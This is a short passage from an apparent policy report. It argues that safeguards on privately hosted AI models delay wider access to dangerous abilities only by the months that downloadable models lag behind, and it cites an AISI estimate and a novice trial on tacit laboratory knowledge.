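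Such controls depend on a company running the model. In December 2025 AISI cited estimates that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap persists, safeguards on private models will delay wider access to their abilities by months, giving governments and laboratories some time to prepare. The need for tacit knowledge may cause a longer delay, but the novice trial suggests that experts can misjudge which laboratory skills are hard to learn alone.
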